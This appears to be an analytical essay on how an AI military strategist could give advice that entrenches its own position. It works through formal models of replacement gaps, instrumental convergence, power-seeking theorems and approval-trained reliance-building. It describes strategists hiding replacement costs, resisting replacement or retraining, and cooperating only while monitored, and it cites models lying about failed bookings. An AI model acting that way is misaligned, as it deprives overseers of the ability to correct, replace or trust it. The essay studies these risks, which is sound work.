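# Self-entrenching advice: how an AI strategist could deepen a state's dependence on it while giving good results

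## What is self-entrenching advice, and how can it go with good results?

Self-entrenching advice favours plans that make the adviser harder to replace, and favours them more than their results justify. A familiar example is a consultant who keeps recommending systems that only the consultant can run. The same worry now applies to AI strategists, meaning AI systems that propose or rank a state's military or security plans, whether or not they also carry them out. Such a system could give plans that work well while leaving the state less and less able to plan without it.

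### How far AI has entered military advice

Most systems in service in late 2026 help staffs with targeting and operational planning, which are some way below grand strategy. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the spread of the best known, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and reports on friendly forces into one picture and helps officers act on it. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (the top-level headquarters that direct American operations) held licences. NATO (2026) declared its own version fully operational in technical terms that June and cleared it for the alliance's classified network.

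China is moving the same way, with some public unease. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) cites research on thousands of procurement requests, which found that the Chinese military was prototyping AI decision support, perhaps to make up for a weak and inexperienced officer corps. The military's official newspaper keeps insisting that the human commander makes the final decision. Lim counted 45 articles making that point about AI in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

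Newer tools come closer to strategic advice. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, though people still select the targets (Richards and Arrington, 2026, *The Machine Staff*). The CIA expects AI "co-workers" to help draft key judgments within a couple of years (Graves, 2026, *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*). None of these systems runs a state's strategy, a more radical future that *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) explores.

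An AI system's plans can be very good when the problem is well prepared. Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system built courses of action (alternative plans for a commander to choose from) in under a minute, and 97% of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. However, the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish.

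AI models do less well on messier problems. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff reads a long and partly contradictory file and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements across ten invented crises, and the best model met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, the pass rate was 58% when a single document stated the answer outright and 33% when the model had to infer it. No human staff took the test, so the scores do not show whether people would do better.

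### Role, access and indispensability

An AI strategist's advice can enlarge its role, its access and its indispensability. All three can grow for perfectly good military reasons.

An AI strategist's role is what it decides in practice, even if it has no formal authority to decide. US air planners need 72 hours to prepare a day's sorties, and they lock the target list 36 hours before execution because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose software that would match aircraft to targets in minutes and work out the knock-on changes when a new target appears, with officers reviewing the result. A strategist might then recommend a campaign against targets that move every few hours. The campaign may be excellent, but the schedule would have to be rewritten faster than people can do it, so the software would propose, many times a day, which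 mission loses its aircraft. Officers would approve each change, but they would have less and less time to work out an alternative.

Access means the data, networks and forces that the system can reach. In another example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four missiles of a type that only specially qualified crews may fire. A squadron has two suitable jets, each able to carry two of the missiles, and two available pilots. The squadron knows whether those pilots are qualified, but the planning software has that information only if somebody gives it the crew records. If a plan relies on matching crews, jets and missiles quickly, the state has a sound reason to open its personnel, fuel and maintenance files to the strategist.

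How indispensable a system is depends on what fails without it. With Maven, a team of 20 in the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a commander plans a campaign around that pace and the software then goes down, the other 1,980 people won't be there to take over. Richards and Arrington favour smaller, more expert staffs, but they warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief in mid-crisis.

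Three terms make dependence easier to measure. The *replacement gap* is how much worse a plan does if the state withdraws the adviser and the next best planner takes over. The gap could be trivial if that planner is a rival AI model but enormous if it is a human staff. *Exit cost* is broader and covers the time, money and lost performance that removing the adviser would involve, including the work of retraining staff and rebuilding data links. *Lock-in* occurs when exit cost keeps an arrangement going even though a better one is available.

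Much then depends on *planning capacity*, the ability of a state's own people to make, judge and run plans without the AI. A state may turn to AI because its officers are inexperienced, as China may be doing. If those officers are its only fallback, it has a wide replacement gap even before the AI gives any advice.

### Four kinds of dependence

Difficulty in giving up an AI strategist does not by itself show that anything has gone wrong. Much of it may come from worthwhile reliance, where the state knows roughly what it would lose by withdrawing and judges that the benefits justify the dependence. Armed forces already depend on satellites and radar in this way. A commander who can free most of a 2,000-person targeting staff for other duties might reasonably accept substantial exposure to software failure.

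Dependence can also build up without anyone seeking it. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains how this could happen. A system that analyses intelligence well becomes more valuable with broader access to data. A system that could speed up operational planning needs links to the command network to be fully useful. So the pressure to relax restrictions grows as the systems improve, and there is an honest case for each extension. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco add that capable software may tempt leaders to cut too many people and too much time from decisions, which would leave the force less resilient if the AI failed.

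Commercial lock-in works through contracts, data formats and prices. Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* sets out the standard economics, in which the cost of switching between incompatible products binds customers to a vendor and gives it market power over them later, so firms compete for that position with introductory offers and price wars. Governments know this problem well. When the US military brought eight AI companies onto its classified networks in 2026, the Department of War promised in *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". NATO likewise says that its version of Maven supports any AI model. An open platform makes it easier to swap one model for another, but it does nothing to maintain a state's own capacity to plan. Even if the strategist's advice were impeccable throughout, a state could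 change suppliers in a week and still have no staff able to plan without a machine.

Self-entrenching advice differs from all of these because the adviser's own recommendations push the state toward needing the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models such an adviser, whose messages change how far people follow it later. The definition doesn't depend on motive. A strategist might give such advice because it aims to stay in place or because training left it with the habit, and the state would be in the same position either way. The categories can also overlap. For example, a company might train its model to prefer plans that run on the company's other products, so that the advice itself would create commercial lock-in.

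Without the words "beyond what the plans' results justify", every useful adviser would meet the definition of self-entrenching, since people come to rely on advice that works. Applying this qualifier means comparing plans on their merits, including the chance of losing the adviser.

### Two plans, with and without the strategist

In this invented example, a state is choosing between two plans to defend a strait. Plan A relies mostly on drills that the state's officers have rehearsed, with the strategist advising on timing. It succeeds 78% of the time with the strategist and 72% if the state has to withdraw the strategist. In plan B, the strategist moves scattered units hour by hour, and the plan succeeds 80% of the time with the strategist and 40% without it. The replacement gap is therefore 6 percentage points for plan A and 40 for plan B.

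Let *q* be the chance that the state has to withdraw the strategist, whether because an enemy cuts the network, engineers find a serious fault or the supplier pulls out. The overall chances of success are:

- Plan A: 0.78(1 − *q*) + 0.72*q* = 0.78 − 0.06*q*
- Plan B: 0.80(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.80 − 0.40*q*

Plan A is better when 0.34*q* is greater than 0.02, that is, when *q* exceeds about 6%. Plan B adds 2 points of success but also 34 points of replacement gap, so the break-even chance is 2 divided by 34.

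| Chance of withdrawal (*q*) | Plan A succeeds | Plan B succeeds | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | B |
| 1% | 77.9% | 79.6% | B |
| 5.9% | 77.6% | 77.6% | about equal |
| 10% | 77.4% | 76.0% | A |
| 20% | 76.8% | 72.0% | A |

At *q* = 1%, B is the better plan. An entirely honest strategist would recommend it, and the state would become much more dependent, but the reliance would be worthwhile. At *q* = 10%, B would still entrench the adviser, but it would give worse results than the alternative.

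The choice between A and B therefore depends heavily on *q*, which is hard to estimate because states have little experience of losing an AI strategist in the middle of a campaign. If officials ask the strategist for the estimate and it answers 3% when the truth is 10%, that answer is enough to make B look better than A, even if every other figure in the briefing is accurate. Plan B may also lower *q* misleadingly. Once withdrawing the system would mean losing 40 points, a government will probably tolerate faults it would otherwise have acted on. It then withdraws the system less often, and the low rate of withdrawal looks like evidence that B was safe.

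Experience won't correct the mistake if the state only counts successes. Suppose it chooses B every time and never withdraws the strategist. Its success rate settles at around 80%, which accurately measures how B does with the strategist in place. But it gives no information about B's 40% fallback, because the record would be the same if the fallback were 75% or 10%. To learn the replacement gap, the state has to see the plan run without the strategist, in an exercise or in a real failure.

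A state's record of past campaigns is weak evidence even of which plan does better with the strategist present. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), distinguishing a 78% success rate from an 80% one takes roughly 6,500 trials of each plan. No state fights that many comparable campaigns. Simulations could supply the trials, but they would show how the plans do without the strategist only if someone also ran them with it switched off.

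A single recommendation of B reveals just as little about why the strategist made it, because different systems could recommend B in the same words for different reasons. One might have weighed a 1% chance of withdrawal and reached the correct answer. Another might never consider withdrawal and only compare 80 with 78, because its training scored plans only with the system present. A third might favour whatever keeps it in its post.

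CNAS describes a simple laboratory case of the same ambiguity. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. It reached the coin every time, and the researchers didn't discover until they moved the coin that the agent had learned to go right. Raising *q* to 10% in the two-plan example serves the same purpose as moving the coin. The system that weighs withdrawal correctly switches to A. The system that ignores withdrawal still recommends B. The system that favours its own position may also recommend B, in which case the change doesn't distinguish between those two.

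Checking the briefing for errors would not settle the matter either, since a case for B can leave out the 40% figure without saying anything false. Graves similarly argues that in intelligence work an AI system selects, ranks and summarises reports before the analyst starts to reason, so an agency that checks only for accuracy can miss how the system has framed the evidence. But a missing figure is weak evidence of self-entrenchment, because current models often leave things out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute about 60% of the missed requirements in their test to plain omission, and the models were especially weak at anticipating the decisions that a situation would force on a commander. A strategist that fails to mention its own replacement gap may therefore be protecting its position or may just have written an incomplete brief.

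## Would a strategist that only wants to win have reason to protect its own position?

A strategist could protect its position without valuing the position itself. Suppose it "wants to win" only in the sense that it ranks plans by the state's chance of victory. If it predicts that the state would do worse under another planner, it has some reason to favour plans that keep it in its post, as a means to victory. This is an application of *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

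### From the chess robot to the strategist

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument at a 2008 conference. Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied in *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) that even chess robots could be harmful.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, described a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that, although nobody gave it a survival instinct. It also has reason to acquire computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. If an engineer tried to make it care about checkers as well, it would resist, because caring about checkers would lead it to play less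 chess.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) thought the word misleading, since most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, without feeling any drive to do so. A strategist's reason for keeping its post would be just as unemotional. Bostrom wrote that the argument applies only to an agent that has a goal extending some way into the future and could help achieve it if still around. A strategist trying to win a war that lasts for months easily meets both conditions.

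However, a strategist has less to lose than the chess robot. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) bases its case for self-preservation on the premise that a robot that is turned off plays no chess. When a state dismisses its strategist, the army keeps fighting under somebody else's plans, so the strategist's goal suffers only to the extent that its successor plans worse. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* derives self-preservation from the premise that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its goals. Whether that holds for a strategist depends on who would replace it.

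The answer also depends on what the system counts as winning. A developer who intends the goal "the state wins" might instead produce "the state wins with my plans" by scoring the system only on its own plans. A strategist with the second goal is in the same situation as the chess robot, because dismissal would end its victories.

Even with the first goal, the strategist might care more about what replaces it than about being replaced. Bostrom notes that software can copy itself and move between machines, so preserving a particular implementation need not matter much to it, while preserving its goal usually would. A strategist that sought victory could therefore accept replacement by a better model with the same goal. But it would have reason to resist being replaced by a model the government had trained to limit escalation, or being retrained to limit escalation itself. Governments change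 their war aims, and they would want their planners to adopt the new ones.

### What an entrenching step is worth

Suppose a strategist is planning one campaign now, expects to plan another later, and gives both equal weight. The later campaign succeeds with probability *W* if the strategist is still in its post and *W* − Δ if the state has replaced it, so Δ is its replacement gap. If the state replaces the strategist between the two campaigns with probability *p*, the later campaign's overall chance of success is *W* − *p*Δ.

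Now suppose the strategist could recommend a plan that only it can run. This entrenching step lowers the chance of replacement by *r*, but it also lowers the present campaign's chance of success by *k*. The later campaign's chance becomes *W* − (*p* − *r*)Δ, which is a gain of *r*Δ. The step pays when:

*r*Δ > *k*

With Δ = 10 percentage points and *r* = 0.3, the strategist would give up as much as 3 points today. For example, if both campaigns have an 80% chance of success under the strategist and *p* is 50%, the chances without the step are 80% now and 75% later. A step that lowers the current chance by 2 points makes both chances 78%, so the expected number of victories rises from 1.55 to 1.56.

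The table shows how much depends on the next best planner, again with *r* = 0.3.

| Next best planner | Δ | Most the strategist would give up today |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI model that is almost as good | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| A competent human staff | 10 points | 3 points |
| A staff that can barely plan without AI | 40 points | 12 points |
| A better AI model with the same goal | −5 points | Nothing, since it gains by leaving |

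A more skilled strategist has a stronger incentive to protect its position, because its Δ is larger. Loyalty to the goal doesn't remove this incentive, because a system that pursues only victory weighs only *k* against *r*Δ. A longer horizon also strengthens the incentive. If the step protected the strategist's post through five later campaigns, the gain would be five times as large, and the strategist would give up as much as 15 points today.

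The incentive is weak when the strategist's job is already safe. Since *r* can't exceed *p*, a strategist with a 5% chance of losing its post would give up at most half a point at Δ = 10. A credible threat of replacement helps the state control the strategist, but it also gives the strategist more to gain from entrenching itself.

The example so far assumes that the step leaves the successor's ability unchanged. But a plan that only the strategist can run may also leave the state's officers out of practice. Suppose the step also lowers the successor's chance of success by 20 points, so that the gap between the strategist and the successor grows from 10 points to 30. The chance of replacement is still 20% after the step, so the later campaign now succeeds 74% of the time, down from the original 75%. A strategist that only wants to win would reject this step even if it did no harm to today's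 campaign.

That changes if the step makes replacement very unlikely. With a 5% chance of replacement left, the later campaign succeeds 78.5% of the time, and the strategist benefits from the entrenchment despite the damage to the staff. It breaks even when the remaining chance is about 17%. So a strategist that only wants to win has reason to keep the human fallback in good condition while its own removal is a real possibility, and to let the fallback deteriorate once removal is very unlikely. If an enemy could cut the network at any time, removal remains a real possibility whatever the government decides. A strategist that valued its post for its own sake would not have this reason to maintain the fallback, so a strategist's advice about training and exercises might show which goal it has.

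### When the sums mislead the strategist

If the strategist's figures are right, an entrenching step that passes the test raises the expected number of victories. A government that cared only about winning should approve the step, and the strategist could openly recommend it on those grounds, so this would be worthwhile reliance. If the figures are wrong or the government wants something besides victory, the same calculation leads the strategist to give self-entrenching advice.

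Suppose the strategist estimates Δ at 10 points when the true value is 4. It would give up 2.5 points now, expecting to gain 3 later, but the state would actually gain only 1.2. Neither side could easily discover the error, because the state's record of campaigns would be too short to reveal a loss of 2 or 3 points, and checking the strategist's estimate of Δ against real campaigns would be just as hard.

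A government may also want to end a war early, stay within the law, or keep certain decisions in the hands of elected officials. If it replaces the strategist for one of these reasons, it may be willing to accept the loss of Δ. A system whose only goal is winning would treat the same decision as a mistake to prevent.

Using an average value of Δ is also a problem for a subtler reason, which is that officials don't usually remove an adviser at random. They may remove one because they have found something wrong with it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the strategist is sound and 10 points better than its successor, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault that makes it 30 points worse. Its average advantage is 6 points. Suppose also that officials would remove it in 80% of the faulty cases and 5% of the sound ones. In the cases where they would remove it, it has a fault 64% of the time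 and is on average 15.6 points worse than its successor, so blocking those removals would lower the state's chance of winning.

A strategist that only wants to win, and understood this, would have reason to let the officials decide. It would reach the opposite conclusion if it were certain of its own soundness or thought the officials were poor judges. Removal for an unrelated reason, such as a budget cut, is also much weaker evidence of a fault.

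### What the power-seeking theorems prove

All of this assumes that we know the strategist's goal. Training might have left it with a different one, so it would be useful to know whether most goals would give it reason to protect its position. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer a general version of this question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite set of states and actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

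"Power" in this theory means the ability to achieve a range of goals. For each possible reward function, Turner and colleagues work out the best that an agent could do from a given state, and they then average the results:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for being in that state at the start, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, because the agent gets only one draw. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Power in this sense measures the agent's options and doesn't involve control over people.

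"Most reward functions" also has a special meaning, based on reshuffling the same rewards among different states. Suppose a world has three final states, shutdown and two others that the agent can reach by staying on, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1. Those rewards can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and the agent does best by staying on in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, at least half of the reshuffled versions of any reward function favour the choice that keeps more options open. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raised the figure to at least three-quarters for avoiding shutdown in one toy world and showed that more symmetries in the environment can strengthen the tendency.

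The conditions are demanding. The agent must act optimally in a finite world it can fully observe, and the larger set of options must contain a copy of the smaller one. The results about shutdown also assume an agent that cares about its average reward over the indefinite long run. If only the next step counts (γ = 0), the tendency to seek power disappears in the paper's main example when rewards are independent draws from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they had no formal account of when power-seeking takes power away from others.

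The theorem gives some reason to suspect that a mistake in training an AI strategist wouldn't remove its incentive to stay. But it counts reshuffled goals without accounting for which of them training is likely to produce. It also has nothing corresponding to *k*, so it can't show how much success a strategist would sacrifice to keep its post. Finally, replacement is milder than the shutdown in the theorem, since the war can still end in many ways after the strategist is gone.

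### When convergence predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. He then considers an agent that maximises its expected success and whose goals are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

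In the simplest case, one position offers everything another does and more. The random agent is more likely to choose the stronger position. If that position extends the agent's reach in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there. This supports the basic form of the *r*Δ condition, in which the agent gives up something now for a better position later.

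Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that these prevent any measure of power from both ranking every pair of positions and predicting what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares a position that lets the agent rule out any one outcome with a position that lets it make any one outcome more likely. With four outcomes, the first position lets the agent eliminate one and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome to 50% and leaves the others at about 17% each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the first position, while an agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second.

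A strategist could face a similar choice between a veto over reckless plans and control of the main offensive. It might prefer the veto if it wants to avoid defeat, or the offensive if it wants total victory. We can't tell which role it will try to enlarge just by predicting that it will seek power.

Tarsney thinks convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, because that position is attractive under almost any goal. It predicts less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. An AI strategist in 2026 works in the second kind of world, among officials, rival suppliers and human staffs. The general theory is therefore little help in predicting what it would do, and it is better to work that out from its particular goal, its successor and its chance of removal.

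Tarsney also points out that one agent can gain power without another losing it. If a group of friends will all defer to whoever suggests a pizza topping, each has complete power over the order. A strategist's larger role can likewise add to a government's power, as long as the government has a usable alternative and can still get what it wants without the strategist's agreement.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he separates what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help with many of his aims, but he won't try to become one because it would take time and he would probably fail. The *r*Δ condition reflects this distinction, since *k* is what the system gives up to make the attempt and *r* is what the attempt achieves. Many informal arguments about AI omit it and infer that a system will try to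 get something from the fact that having it would help.

Gallow also uses randomly chosen desires, and finds that these desires are as likely to favour one act as the other in a single choice between two. He finds three weaker biases. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, and in many decisions it is more likely to keep its present desires than to change them. In a sequence of decisions, it leans toward options that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival or gathering resources.

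In the strait example, plan B gives the strategist far more decisions to make than plan A. The bias toward later choices might therefore make a strategist with unknown goals favor B, other things being equal, even if it had no attachment to its post. But the same bias can also lead an agent to put itself at risk. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. If its desires are random and all else is equal, it is much more likely to play. A strategist with this bias might choose a risky campaign with many later decisions over a quiet arrangement that guaranteed its job.

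### How strong a claim self-entrenching advice needs

Much of the disagreement about instrumental convergence comes from people defending claims of different strength under one name. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
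- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on the third claim, and Thorstad argues that the leading defences of that claim don't establish it.

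Self-entrenching advice needs only a modest form of the second. The strategist must sometimes favour a plan that secures its role over one with a slightly better expected result. In Thorstad's terms, this is closer to drawing a salary than to robbing a bank, and ordinary scruples are less likely to prevent it. Recommending a plan with a 78% chance of success over one with an 80% chance breaks no law, and it may not seem like a betrayal to anyone, including the strategist.

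Thorstad's objections to Turner and colleagues are also weaker against this smaller claim. His first objection is that their theorem concerns resistance to shutdown, which explains how a system that already aims to disempower humanity might succeed, but not why it would have that aim. With self-entrenching advice, though, resistance to removal is the behaviour we want to explain.

His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem's way of counting implies that most agents would tend to enter it. Either designers can avoid the danger by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or sophisticated agents would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The *r*Δ condition doesn't depend on counting states, so this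 objection doesn't affect it.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so a rearranged version of those values is irrelevant unless the agent could easily have ended up with it. He gives the example of helping an old lady across the street instead of robbing her. If the values he places on those two acts were swapped, he would rob her, but that hardly means he was lucky not to become a robber. This objection is a serious problem for using the theorem to predict what goals training will produce, but it doesn't affect the case here, where winning is assumed to be the strategist's goal.

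Two of Thorstad's other points do apply to the strategist. He doubts that AI systems are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them, and if they don't work that way, the calculation may not describe anything that happens in the system. He also argues that language models understand human values well enough to avoid crude readings of their instructions. When he told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to cure cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model would not interpret "win the war" in a monstrous way. It is much weaker evidence about a 2-point preference between two respectable plans, because a model could understand human values and still have no reason to refuse either one.

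A strategist whose estimates are right never gives up more than *r*Δ, and the state still wins most of the campaigns it would have won. Concluding that this leads to disaster requires further premises, such as a staff that can no longer plan, or a serious fault that officials discover only after removing the strategist has become too risky. Even so, a 3-point drop in a country's chance of winning a war is large by ordinary standards. A strategist could also take such a step many times, and each step that widened the replacement gap would make the next one worth more.

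### When the incentive disappears

The clearest way to remove the incentive is to make the state's freedom to replace the strategist part of the strategist's goal. Suppose the strategist treats interference with that freedom as a loss of *c* points. The condition for taking an entrenching step becomes *r*Δ > *k* + *c*, which no step meets if *c* is large enough. Omohundro similarly proposed adding terms to the chess robot's goal that give weight to other people's interests.

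Interference is hard to define. Under plan B, officials may dismiss the strategist at any time, but doing so would reduce success by 40 points. A goal that protects only the formal right of dismissal would put no limit on that loss. If the goal instead forbids any increase in the loss, the strategist would have to reject plan B even when it is the better plan. A more workable goal might have the strategist report each plan's replacement gap and leave the trade-off to the officials. Whether training can reliably instil such a goal is a separate question for the discussion of safeguards.

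A different case is a strategist that leaves its post open only to avoid being caught. Suppose an entrenching step lowers the chance of replacement by 0.4 if nobody notices, but there is a 20% chance that officials notice, which raises the chance of replacement by 0.5. The net value of *r* is then 0.22, and with Δ = 10 the strategist would give up at most 2.2 points, compared with 4 if detection were impossible. Better monitoring could bring *r* below zero, but it wouldn't change the strategist's goal. Bostrom warns that an agent that cooperates for instrumental reasons will stop when its situation changes, and here a busy month in which nobody checked the plans might be enough of a change.

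The incentive also disappears if the system cares only about the current question. If γ is the weight it gives to the later campaign, the condition is γ*r*Δ > *k*, and at γ = 0 no sacrifice today is worth making. A narrow, urgent goal can have the same effect. In Gallow's example, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because gathering them would delay the delivery.

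Military questions rarely have such a short horizon. "How should the state win this campaign?" may cover six months, and a strategist that cared only about the answer would still care who was planning in the fifth month. Winning isn't an obvious stopping point either. Bostrom observes that even an agent built to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to check that it had really made 32, if it had nothing better to do. A strategist could similarly go on making a victory more secure. To shorten the strategist's horizon, the state would probably have to divide the work into small questions and score each separately, which might sacrifice some of the long-range planning that made the strategist valuable. A short horizon also gives no protection when two plans are equally good today and one of them entrenches the strategist, because its choice between them is then arbitrary.

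Finally, the strategist may have no stable goal, a possibility that Gallow and Thorstad both leave open for AI systems. A model that pursued victory in one briefing and caution in the next would have no consistent reason to protect its own position. It could still favour plans that entrenched it, for instance because training had rewarded advice that officials liked.

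## Can rewarding approval produce such advice without any ambition in the system?

In principle it can. Suppose a developer trains a strategist to earn high ratings, totalled over months, from the officers it advises. If officers who already follow the advice also rate it more highly, increasing their reliance now will raise later ratings. Training could then favour advice that builds dependence, even if the system has no goals about its own position or the war.

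### From news feeds to chatbots

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) described the general problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A program that predicts what readers will click can become more accurate by learning more about its readers or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. This incentive may exist without the program learning to act on it, but a change in the training method can lead the program to do so.

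In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program played a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always increased the reward in the current round, while cooperating increased it in the next. Programs set to maximize only the current round's reward defected, as intended. The researchers then added an outer selection step that repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring programs with copies of the best. Many programs began to cooperate, giving up reward now for more later, although nobody had changed the rewards. A developer who trains a strategist on ratings of single answers, but keeps whichever version officers return to most, would be adding a similar selection step.

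In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to tell users that their flight was booked when the booking tool had failed. A model that learned to encourage harmful habits such as drug use almost always justified this in its written reasoning as good for the user. An AI strategist with similar training might sincerely describe a plan that deepens the state's dependence on it as good for the state, and its reasoning might never mention its own position.

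Companies train chatbots on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly to earn heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active a week or two later. The version trained most heavily for hearts earned 28% more of them in live tests. Too much of this training also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

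### Oberman's model

Oberman works out when an adviser rewarded for approval would do best by building reliance. The user follows the advice with probability ε in each round and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes as follows:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ is the fraction of reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly a message builds reliance. Since η multiplies 1 − ε, the share of decisions that don't yet follow the advice, each message adds less as reliance grows.

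The adviser has two kinds of message. A plain answer is as useful as possible and builds no reliance (η = 0). A cultivating message builds reliance but is slightly less useful, so it earns *c* less approval now. The reward in each round is:

approval for the message itself + αε

The last term is the extra approval that comes from reliance. Oberman includes it on the grounds that a user who already defers to the adviser second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher. As before, γ is the weight on the future, in this case the weight the adviser gives the next round relative to the current one.

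A strategist could give officers a military plan they can run from a printed schedule, or one that needs fresh instructions from the strategist every hour. Officers find the second plan a nuisance and rate it slightly lower, which is *c*. After weeks of carrying out hourly instructions, following them becomes a habit, which is the effect of η. The officers also query later briefings less and rate them higher, which is α.

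A cultivating message sent when reliance is zero adds η to reliance, and therefore αη to the next round's approval. The gain carries on into later rounds, shrinking as reliance fades and as the adviser discounts the future. It totals γαη/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). The message pays if that total exceeds *c*, which happens when γ is above a threshold:

γ* = *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ))

Oberman proves that an adviser at or below this threshold does best by always giving the plain answer.

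In the paper's main example, α = 1, *c* = 0.1, η = 0.01 and δ = 0, so the threshold for γ is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.90, the first cultivating message would add 0.09 of later approval, which is less than *c*, so the adviser never sends it. At γ = 0.95, the same message adds 0.19, which is more than *c*, and the adviser starts to cultivate.

| Patience (γ) | Later approval from the first cultivating message (cost 0.1) | Reliance at which cultivation stops | Cultivating rounds, starting from zero |
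|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.115 | 13% | 14 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 47% | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 90% | 229 |

The advisers at 0.90 and 0.95 are rewarded in the same way each round and differ only in how much weight they give to future rewards. Testing a strategist on single briefings could therefore miss the behaviour.

### Why cultivation comes early and then stops

When reliance doesn't fade (δ = 0), the adviser stops cultivating once reliance reaches:

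1 − *c*(1 − γ)/(αηγ)

At γ = 0.95, a cultivating message adds 0.19 × (1 − ε) to later approval, because it can only win over the share of decisions, 1 − ε, that the user still makes alone. That gain falls to 0.1, the penalty for sending the message, when ε is about 0.47. Each message closes 1% of the remaining distance to full reliance, so ε takes 64 rounds to rise from zero to that level.

Cultivation comes first because an earlier message raises approval in more rounds. Moving one cultivating message a round earlier increases the present value of its penalty by 0.005, but adds a round of higher approval worth 0.0095 × (1 − ε). The gain exceeds the added penalty until reliance reaches the same 47%, so the best course is one unbroken run of cultivation, followed by plain answers forever.

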